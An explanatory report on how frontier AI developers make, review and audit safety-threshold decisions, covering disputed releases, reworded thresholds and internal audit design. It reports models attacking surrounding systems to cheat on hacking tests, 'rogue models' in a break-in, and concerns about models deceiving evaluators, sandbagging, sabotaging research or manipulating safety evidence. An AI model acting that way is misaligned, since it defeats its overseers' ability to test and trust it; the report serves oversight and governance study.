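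Anthropic comes fairly close to this in its Risk Reports. Each report must cover changes to the company's safeguards, any safety goals it missed, and its decisions to use certain powerful models internally between reports. Anthropic has to explain how it made those decisions and whether they still look reasonable given new information. These reviews are regular and mostly public, and the chief executive and the RSO approve them. In August, Anthropic corrected its February 2026 risk rating, which shows that the process can produce an unwelcome answer.

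But Anthropic's promise to judge past decisions applies only to internal deployments that no Risk Report would otherwise cover. For public releases, Anthropic reassesses each model's current risk but doesn't have to ask whether it was right to release the model. If testers discovered in June that a model released in March was better at biology than anyone had thought, the next Risk Report should contain a higher estimate of its ability. Anthropic wouldn't have to explain why the March tests were too easy, or whether the same tests had led it to misjudge other models.

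Anthropic's internal and outside reviews of its compliance with the RSP don't clearly fill this gap. The outside review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes", so it could miss a threshold decision that followed every procedure and was still wrong. The chief executive and the RSO also approve the retrospective review of internal deployments, so they are judging decisions that at least one of them probably made.

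OpenAI reviews its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but the framework has no scheduled review of past threshold decisions. The closest example is a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes in 2024, in which the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) made recommendations in five areas. OpenAI adopted and published the recommendations but did not commit to repeating the review.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could make that reasoning fail. This record is a good starting point for a regular review, because a reviewer could check six months later whether any of those conditions had occurred. OpenAI also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities, and this is a strong reason to check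 old decisions against later evidence.

### Whether executives should decide

One argument for leaving threshold decisions to executives is that they can decide quickly. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra within days of the evaluations that prompted it, and a committee of part-time directors would struggle to work that fast. Executives also have easier access to the people who ran the tests. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

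A chief executive who finds that a model is too dangerous can also stop the work the same day and pay for better safeguards. If the decision turns out badly, it is clear who is responsible, whereas members of a large committee can each blame the others.

The main argument against letting executives decide is commercial pressure. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold can delay a product while competitors release theirs, and the executives who make the finding are also responsible for the company's revenue. Anthropic acknowledges that work on its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which could add to the pressure. Even an honest executive who gives the company the benefit of the doubt in each of ten close cases may make several mistakes in its favor.

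Defenders of executive control can cite OpenAI's handling of Astra. OpenAI's own staff concluded that the model was dangerous enough for the highest category, and the company delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks. This is evidence that a developer will rule against its own product even when the ruling causes delays. But the decision came shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, when regulators and journalists were watching OpenAI closely, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do under less scrutiny.

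Speed also matters much more when stopping a model than when releasing one. An executive should be able to halt a model immediately if it may be dangerous, but a release can usually wait a few days while directors read the evidence and the staff's objections. Anthropic could keep its current procedure for most decisions and require the board and the LTBT to approve the first release of a model past each threshold. It has only four thresholds, so this would add very few meetings.

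## Disputed threshold decisions and skipped reviews

Insiders and outside critics have accused several developers of skipping a review that their own rules required, or of interpreting a rule too loosely. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, so evidence about earlier disputes comes mostly from insiders, some of whom have since testified under oath. In later disputes, anyone can compare the published rule with what the company did.

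### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. That year Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation in The New Yorker by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. They reported that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice.

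Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's exit agreement, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed that it had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, gave a similar account in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

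OpenAI's share of the blame is less clear. If OpenAI advised against the test, the main failure was Microsoft's, and the joint board had no practical way to stop a partner that already had access to the model. But OpenAI's directors also worried about how the company had handled the matter, and according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of the reasons they briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Neither company is known to have strengthened the joint board's powers in response.

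### GPT-4 Turbo

The next dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023 while the same board was in place. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, testified under oath in a video that the court heard in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the board. Lawyers asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no".

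Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel. According to AI Directory, a website that covers AI products, Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and Murati made sure the model went through the board.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger accusation. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo said this while asking an expert witness to assume certain facts, so it isn't evidence. Murati's account is more reliable because she was directly involved. In her account, someone tried to skip the review, or misunderstood whether it was necessary, and she stopped it from being skipped.

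Altman may have misunderstood some legal advice. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't settle this question because the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

The review went ahead because one executive doubted what she had heard and asked a lawyer. OpenAI could have made it less dependent on her by requiring the legal team to put any exemption in writing and send it to the safety board. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and directors with such doubts need a record that doesn't pass through the chief executive.

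### GPT-4o

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework was in force when the company released GPT-4o in May 2024. It allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the risk in each category was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into about a week to meet its launch date. Some staff complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the Preparedness team agreed the schedule had been tight but said the team had completed the tests. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

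The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testers had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. Its sources said a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. In its August safety report, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, which was low enough for release.

These accounts come from unnamed staff, so they are weaker evidence than sworn testimony, but OpenAI's own tester confirmed the central point about time. The framework set no minimum period for testing, so the hurry was probably not a breach, though it did make mistakes more likely. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled*, describe a similar complaint about OpenAI's next major model after GPT-4o.

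In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's framework changed the rule, making automated tests the first step and slower expert assessment optional. That lets staff test more models in less time, but it doesn't guarantee time to check a surprising result, and a lack of time was the reported problem with GPT-4o. A company could monitor this quite easily by recording the number of days between testers receiving the final model and the decision to release it.

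### Late documents from Google and xAI

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on the abilities, limits and risks of significant new models it released to the public. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short report on the model and its safety tests, until about three weeks later. After journalists and AI policy researchers noticed that the card was missing, Google said that the release was "experimental" and that the documents would follow when the model became generally available.

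The pledge set no deadline, which supports Google's position, but many people were already using the model, and the missing information mattered. Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, though not the capability threshold. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments. Google said it was keeping them. It had published the model card by then, but had not conceded that an experimental release needs one from the first day.

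xAI's failure leaves less room for argument. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, which made the deadline 10 May. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, pointed out that the date had passed with no new version. xAI published its framework on 20 August, more than three months late. In July it had also released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report, which it supplied in August. The company eventually did what it had promised, but it did not publicly explain the delay or describe any change that would prevent another.

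### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it launched as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The model had passed preset thresholds on three kinds of test: professional hacking challenges, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and operations against simulated networks. OpenAI considered these results necessary but not sufficient for High, and applied the level because it could not rule out that the model had reached it.

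The margin seems to have been small. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, too inconsistent to count as High. On the web application test, which OpenAI used to measure consistency, the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%.

The dispute was about which safeguards a High rating required. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released the model without the framework's safeguards against misalignment, which are supposed to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said these safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown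 such autonomy in tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously and that the company should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

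OpenAI disclosed its reading in the system card on the day of release, and its advisers had considered the question. But it applied two standards of proof to the same model. It took precautions for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, but went without them for autonomy because the model had not demonstrated the ability. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. If it had treated doubt about autonomy as it treated doubt about cybersecurity, it would have had to apply the extra safeguards.

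California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI explained its reading in the system card but left the ambiguous sentence in the framework, so the next reader would have the same problem. It changed its conduct only after the Hugging Face break-in, when it extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its most capable models used tools. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions.)

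### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of its RSP took effect. It announced the model and published a risk analysis on 7 April. The online post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the analysis may have been due earlier. The arguments in Anthropic's defence come from the post and its comments, not from the company.

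Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already required the company to publish a discussion of a new model between Risk Reports in two cases. If Anthropic publicly deployed a model "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, it had to publish the discussion with no grace period. It had 30 days to do so for a model used internally that could pose significant risks "above and beyond" those of its public models.

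**Public deployment.** Anthropic accepted in the system card that Mythos was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in its February report. The remaining question is whether Anthropic "publicly deployed" Mythos, a term the policy did not define. On 7 April Anthropic gave access only to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many of the launch partners had already been using it for several weeks.

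The best defence is that a deployment is public only if any member of the public can use it. On this reading, Mythos had not been publicly deployed even on 7 April, so the duty never arose and Anthropic published its analysis voluntarily.

However, Anthropic cited this same duty in the system card as a reason for publishing it. If access for 40 organisations counted as public, it is hard to see why earlier access for some of the world's largest technology companies did not. One commenter suggested that Anthropic might have copied the passage from an earlier card, or drafted it when it still planned a general release. That is plausible, and the passage does use the looser phrase "we release" where the policy has "publicly deploy". But either explanation would mean that Anthropic misdescribed its obligation in the document meant to show that it was meeting that obligation.

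**Internal use.** Mythos had to pose significant additional risk to trigger the 30-day duty. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also wrote that the model's improved abilities could "significantly affect our previous risk assessment", and that staff used it extensively as an autonomous agent. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which concluded that Mythos should probably have triggered the duty. The author was less sure, because a risk can be higher than before without being significantly higher. The policy automatically included models that Anthropic used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", but extensive use as an agent may fall short of that.

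Even if Mythos counted, the 30 days began only when Anthropic determined that it counted, and the policy set no deadline for that determination. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the model posed when it first deployed the model internally. That uncertainty is worrying for safety, but it helps the company's case on compliance because it makes a later determination more believable.

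| Reading of RSP 3.0 | When the discussion was due | Publication on 7 April was |
|---|---|---|
| Only general availability is public deployment | Never | Voluntary |
| Public deployment began with the announcement | 7 April | On time |
| Public deployment began with the launch partners | When they got access, several weeks earlier | Several weeks late |
| Internal use counted, and Anthropic determined this on 24 February | 26 March | 12 days late |
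| Internal use counted, and Anthropic determined this on or after 8 March | 7 April or later | On time |
| Internal use did not pose significant additional risk | Never | Voluntary |

The argument that Anthropic breached its policy is stronger for public deployment than for internal use, because it relies on Anthropic's own description of its duty. Neither argument is conclusive. On the reading most favourable to Anthropic, neither clause required it to publish, and it still released a detailed analysis when it announced the model. But on that reading, the policy has rules for public and internal models and none for a powerful model available to dozens of outside companies.

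The post's author considered the possible delay unimportant in itself, but thought a company that struggles to follow a simple checklist is likely to struggle with harder judgments too. Anthropic could settle most of the dispute by publishing the date partners first got access and the date, if any, on which it made the internal determination.

Anthropic revised these clauses in May. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) limits the internal duty to risks from misalignment and automated research, and the company compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. This avoids repeated reports about similar models. Successive small increases still trigger the duty eventually, because the comparison is always with the last models that Anthropic analysed. But the policy still doesn't define public deployment or set a deadline for the internal determination,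 the two gaps that caused the dispute.

### Anthropic's reworded thresholds

Anthropic also reworded its capability thresholds three times between April and July 2026. It described the April changes as "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that the changes to the automated research threshold were partly substantive. A clarification should not change whether any realistic model meets a threshold, so the best way to check whether a change is only a clarification is to apply the old and new wordings to the same model.

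| Threshold | Version 3.0, February | Version 3.4, July |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | A heavily used AI system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Same definition under a new name |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A model significantly helps expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | A model can replace scarce world-leading experts throughout the making and use of a weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19 |
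| Automated AI research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation |

Anthropic's misalignment change is a clarification that replaces the title "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" with "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" and would not change the verdict on any model.

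Anthropic revised the weapons threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern", making it harder to cross in some cases and easier in others. A model might greatly speed up a skilled team's design of a new pathogen but be unable to help the team spread it. That could count as significant help under the February wording, but the model would not cross the new threshold because it can't replace an expert from start to finish. A model that could guide a team all the way to a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one, which required far greater damage. Anthropic also fixed the baseline for comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which prevents the threshold from rising as people get used to stronger tools.

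For automated research, the new wording mostly makes the acceleration test harder to meet. The old baseline was the pace of progress in 2018–2024. To meet the new test, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI. If that pace were already 1.5 times the 2018–2024 rate, progress would have to reach three times the old rate instead of twice. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain, because the gains multiply.

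The company must also expect the trend to lead to still faster progress. But Anthropic also made the threshold easier to meet by adding the test of replacing all its researchers, which a model could pass even if progress had not sped up. The July revision made the threshold harder to meet again by excluding AI tools that merely offset a slowdown.

Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some of the old wording was hard to apply. But the timing of the April revision deserves scrutiny, because changing a threshold when a model is close to it invites suspicion that the company did so to keep the model from crossing it. The revision took effect five days before Anthropic announced Mythos, which staff had been using for more than five weeks. In the system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not crossed the automated research threshold, but held this view "with less confidence than for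 any prior model".

The new wording probably did not decide the outcome in this case, because Anthropic stated its conclusion in the old terms, finding that Mythos did not compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic could make this a rule by publishing its verdict under both wordings for the first model it assesses after any change. If the verdicts differed, readers would know that the threshold had moved and could judge whether the reasons were good enough.

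### The Hugging Face models and Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

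In July 2026 several specialists argued that the models in the Hugging Face break-in had already done enough to qualify as Critical. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who thought they qualified on a plain reading of the framework. He also saw room for dispute, because "all severity levels" might require a more serious exploit, such as one that takes deep control of an operating system. The second test doesn't contain that phrase, but OpenAI could still have questioned whether the targets were well protected.

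OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level. On 7 August it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Sol was one of the two models in the break-in. The other was unreleased, and OpenAI did not name it or state a separate level for it.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model not involved in the break-in. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release. The company was already slowing its work because of the break-in, so it is hard to separate the delays caused by the finding from those caused by the break-in.

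| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, including some of Astra's training |
| 7 August | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Still held back its largest planned training run and many other workloads |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
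| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical; still held back some small experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted |

Because of the finding, OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments, which left other research waiting. Customers were affected too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

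OpenAI also published evidence that the safeguards had improved. It built a test in which models faced impossible or very hard hacking tasks and had tempting opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers and other protections would still need to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

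OpenAI may not have followed its rule exactly. The framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards suited to that level. OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a slowdown, and the company continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. On a strict reading, the halt should have applied to all work on Astra from 7 August, because OpenAI treats a model as past a threshold when it can't rule that out.

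OpenAI has a good answer, because the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified the standards. It announced stricter controls on the same day as its finding, then paused the work that did not meet them. It says the new requirements were in place before it restarted the large run. OpenAI was more cautious here than with GPT-5.3-Codex, when it used its doubt about the model's autonomy as a reason to leave safeguards out.

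An auditor would still need to check whether each paused workload met the new controls before it resumed. The auditor could do this from a record of every paused workload that listed the missing controls, who confirmed that they had been put in place, and who approved the restart. The approval would be more credible if it came from someone who was not waiting for the workload's results.

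## Whether any developer has an independent internal audit

An internal audit team checks both the people who build the models and the people who manage the risks, and reports its findings to the board of directors. It is separate from both groups because someone waiting for a training run to restart, for example, is badly placed to judge whether restarting is safe. Neither Anthropic's RSP nor OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names such a team, although both companies have arrangements that do part of its job.

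### The three lines model

Most listed companies divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association. The first line is the people who run the work and manage its risks day to day. The second is specialists, such as compliance and security staff, who help the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third is internal auditors, who can judge how well the first two are doing because they don't run the work or manage its risks.

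At an AI developer, engineers might run the classifiers that block help with weapons, while risk specialists set the standard and monitor the results. An internal auditor would check whether the classifiers ran on all the traffic they were meant to cover, and whether the specialists would have noticed any gap in coverage.

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that boards need such a function because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report, which may, for instance, rest on a flawed method.

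An audit team's independence depends partly on who appoints its head. If the chief executive can dismiss that person or set their pay, the head of audit could lose their job for reporting a critical finding, so the board should control the appointment. The auditors should also report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee, so that no executive can soften the findings before the board sees them.

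Access matters as much as reporting lines. Under the IIA's standards, auditors should have access to all the records, systems and people they need, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Auditors with less access should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. Auditors should also keep a finding open until they have seen evidence that the fix is in place. If the manager responsible for a fault can declare it fixed, the board may never learn that it came back.

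People also use "internal audit" more loosely, for any check by a company's own staff. Schuett means only a permanent, independent team of the kind described here. A company could truthfully say it audits itself without having such a team.

### Schuett's argument

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues that auditors would find weak risk management that others miss. Developers rely heavily on model evaluations, which can mislead. Staff may not test for a particular ability, or laboratory results may not reliably predict what the model does in the world. The people who run the tests may have built the model and want to release it. A model might also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

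Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. To check compliance with the safety framework, they could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. Schuett thinks this check is necessary because pausing a model is so expensive that the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. They might follow the framework only superficially.

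The second benefit is a better-informed board. Schuett cites the dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 by OpenAI directors who reportedly felt that he had withheld information, but acknowledges that it is hard to tell what auditors would have changed. Mira Murati's later testimony about GPT-4 Turbo makes the example somewhat stronger. An auditor could have asked the lawyers for their written advice on whether the model could bypass the safety board, then told the directors the answer.

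Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. This isn't one of their usual roles, but they are independent of management and, as insiders, can handle confidential material. Anthropic's staff can already bypass the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), but the RSP guarantees only that they can report to another executive instead, unless the report is about the RSO's conduct. An auditor would let them report to someone outside management.

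Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is moderate at best, because well-run companies are more likely to have both good auditors and good controls. Nobody has measured the effect at an AI developer. Schuett concedes that auditors slow work down, that senior managers can gain influence over them, and that a team's quality depends on its members.

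### A design for AI developers

Gomez and colleagues, writing for the AI Governance Taskforce at the London organisation Arcadia Impact, build on the general case by recommending audits at three levels, because each level alone would miss something.

| Level | What an auditor might ask | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the classifiers still block dangerous answers when testers attack them? | Results go out of date quickly as attacks improve |
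| System | Does monitoring detect misuse in live use, and can staff contain it? | Results don't show how dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Did any release go ahead despite recorded, unresolved safety concerns? | Good procedures can hide failing technical controls |

Governance audits alone can miss serious problems, though a company might be tempted to stop at them because they are the cheapest and least disruptive kind. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known software flaws unpatched and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the policies could have found nothing wrong.

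Gomez and colleagues favour a head of audit inside the company who can call on outside specialists. Insiders know the systems and can examine confidential information without sending it outside the company, while outsiders bring technical skills and are more visibly independent. The balance can change over time, as it did at Monzo, a British bank that used an outside provider for all its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work, and had a largely in-house team by 2024. A developer could also recruit auditors from its own safety teams, but they should not audit controls they recently helped to design.

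The head of audit proposes a plan, usually covering a year, and the board approves it. To write the plan, auditors start with the company's main risks, trace how each one could lead to harm, and list the controls along the way. The full list of things they could audit is called the audit universe. They would normally examine high-risk areas every year, with unscheduled reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Gomez and colleagues think AI developers should also update the plan during the year because their risks change so fast.

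Auditors could examine the most sensitive material, such as model weights, in a "clean room", a closed computing environment from which they cannot export data. The company could limit and record each session, and only the technical auditors would need this access.

Many of the proposed tests are quite simple:

- Compare the digital fingerprint of the model that staff tested with that of the model the company released, to confirm that they are the same.
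- Look for cases in which the safety framework stopped or changed a release. If there are none after several years, the auditor should find out whether staff are applying the rules at all.
- Check whether each serious incident led to a change in the model, the controls or the company's rules.

Every finding then gets a risk rating, a recommended fix, a named owner and a response from management. In one invented example, a company deletes the records of suspicious conversations before its investigators can use them, so the investigators can't establish the cause of an incident. The auditor recommends keeping such records longer, perhaps for 90 days. Before closing the finding, the auditor would need evidence that the company had done so.

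### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviews compare

In a single sentence, RSP 3.4 commits Anthropic to "regularly conduct an internal review of our implementation of this policy". It does not specify who conducts the review, how often, who receives the results or what happens to the findings. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the obvious person to organise it, but he would then be reviewing his own work. Anthropic could also meet the commitment by having its board appoint an independent auditor.

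The review Anthropic published in October 2024 shows what a developer can find by examining itself. Besides the late evaluations and the missing techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, Anthropic found two other shortfalls. Staff had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous rule may have required an update. In one area, they had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

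All four shortfalls concerned model evaluations, and Anthropic judged the risk from each shortfall to be minimal. The company deserves credit for publishing them when it had no obvious need to. But an independent auditor would have wanted to know whether the reviewers examined the safeguards as closely as the evaluations, and whether the people who judged the risk were also responsible for the shortfalls.

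OpenAI relies on "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to ensure its risk management follows the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It also assesses at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate, taking account of factors its legal department considers, such as new laws and changes in model capabilities. OpenAI promises, only in connection with the EU Code, to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the framework.

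Legal and compliance staff belong to the second line. They can be quite independent of the engineers and often find breaches that engineers miss. But lawyers also defend the company, so one who discovers a breach has to consider how the finding would look in court. This is a practical concern with California suing OpenAI over its safeguards. An auditor who reports to the board has less reason to keep the finding out of writing.

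| | Independent internal audit | Anthropic's internal review | OpenAI's legal and compliance reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | A separate audit team | Not specified | Probably legal and compliance staff |
| Who appoints its head | The board | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who receives the findings | The board or its audit committee | Not specified | Not specified |
| What reviewers can see | Everything the audit needs | Not specified | Not specified |
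| Who tracks the fixes | The auditors, until they have evidence | Not specified | Not specified, though the EU Code promise includes a remediation plan |

The closest OpenAI comes to a proper audit is in information security. It has outside SOC 2 type 2 audits and is certified under ISO 27001, the international standard for it. That standard requires internal audits, so OpenAI should already have people who conduct them. These audits can show whether the company protects its model weights, but they would not normally show whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen all the evidence before a release, or whether a classifier was running on every platform.

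A company marked "Not specified" may still have internal auditors. When Schuett updated his article in 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit team, but he was relying on public information and noted that companies might use other names. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues wrote that there was "little evidence" that anyone was using internal audit to check compliance with safety frameworks. OpenAI uses its framework to comply with the EU Code, which requires internal assurance, so it should have assigned someone to provide it.

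### The listed technology companies

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon very probably have internal auditors, since each is a large listed company or belongs to one, and Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard among listed companies. But those auditors may not test compliance with the safety framework, because the profession has traditionally concentrated on finance.

The decision-makers that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI described in their 2025 frameworks couldn't act as independent internal auditors, because they would have been checking their own work. But a company could have a separate audit team without mentioning it in its safety framework. An audit committee charter that covered the framework, or a job advertisement for an auditor to test the framework, would be good evidence of such a team.

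OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public, which tends to lead a company to set up an audit team. The team would probably start with the accounts, and investors couldn't be sure that it also checked the safeguards against biological weapons.

### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

Anthropic has had an internal Alignment Stress-Testing team since about 2024, with an explicit mandate to show through experiments how the company's alignment strategies could fail. Schuett suggests that technically skilled auditors could do similar work, such as testing whether a model can deceive its evaluators.

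The team also reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would carry out sabotage, at the company's request (Anthropic, 2025). The team could read all the text that Anthropic had cut from the public version and was asked to comment on the cuts. Anthropic published the team's review alongside one by the outside evaluator METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the same argument that the risk was very low but not negligible.

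This review is better than ordinary comments from colleagues, because the team had full access to the report and the team's criticism became public. Anthropic has continued with some form of internal review. It gave METR a draft of the internal review for the February 2026 Risk Report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

The team's scope is still narrower than internal audit's. It examines whether the company's arguments and techniques would hold up against a deceptive model. An auditor would also check routine matters, such as whether contractors' traffic went through the classifiers and whether anyone had fixed the faults in the last report. The team also does alignment research at the company whose alignment work it judges, and its published role does not include reporting to the board or tracking fixes. Anthropic could keep the team as it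 is and have auditors draw on its expertise.

### Claude's 24-minute review

In August 2026 Anthropic gave an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and the company's codebase, and asked it whether the draft Risk Report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. It began by disclosing a conflict of interest, as "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models", and described the draft as candid and largely faithful.

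Claude then made three criticisms. It called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". The report also relied on a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data, but that mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the data. Finally, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. Claude also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating.

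Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it released the report anyway. A board given these findings by a human auditor might well have asked for the extra time, especially because the first meant that the report could leave readers too reassured.

Claude's review had good access to material. Few human reviewers could search that much in under half an hour, and a company could repeat the review for every draft at little cost. Mowshowitz shares one of Claude's concerns, that training can undermine the tests a company later uses to judge a model. The criticisms were specific enough for staff to check against the records, so their value doesn't depend on trusting Claude.

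A clean result would have been much weaker evidence, because the report was partly about whether Claude models might deceive or sabotage their developer, and a model that did so would have a reason to approve a reassuring draft. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that once AI can automate research, developers should allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Using another company's model would reduce the conflict of interest but would give a competitor's product access to confidential files.

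Anthropic also chose the reviewer, set the question and decided what to do with the answer. It could make the review more independent by letting the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust write the instructions and receive the unedited result.

### What a sample can and cannot find

Auditors can rarely check everything, so they take samples. Suppose that classifiers fail to run on 1% of a developer's exchanges, and an auditor checks 300 exchanges picked at random to see whether the classifiers ran. Each check has a 99% chance of missing the fault, so the chance that all 300 miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

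The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the share of traffic that lacks the safeguard, so rarer faults need much larger samples.

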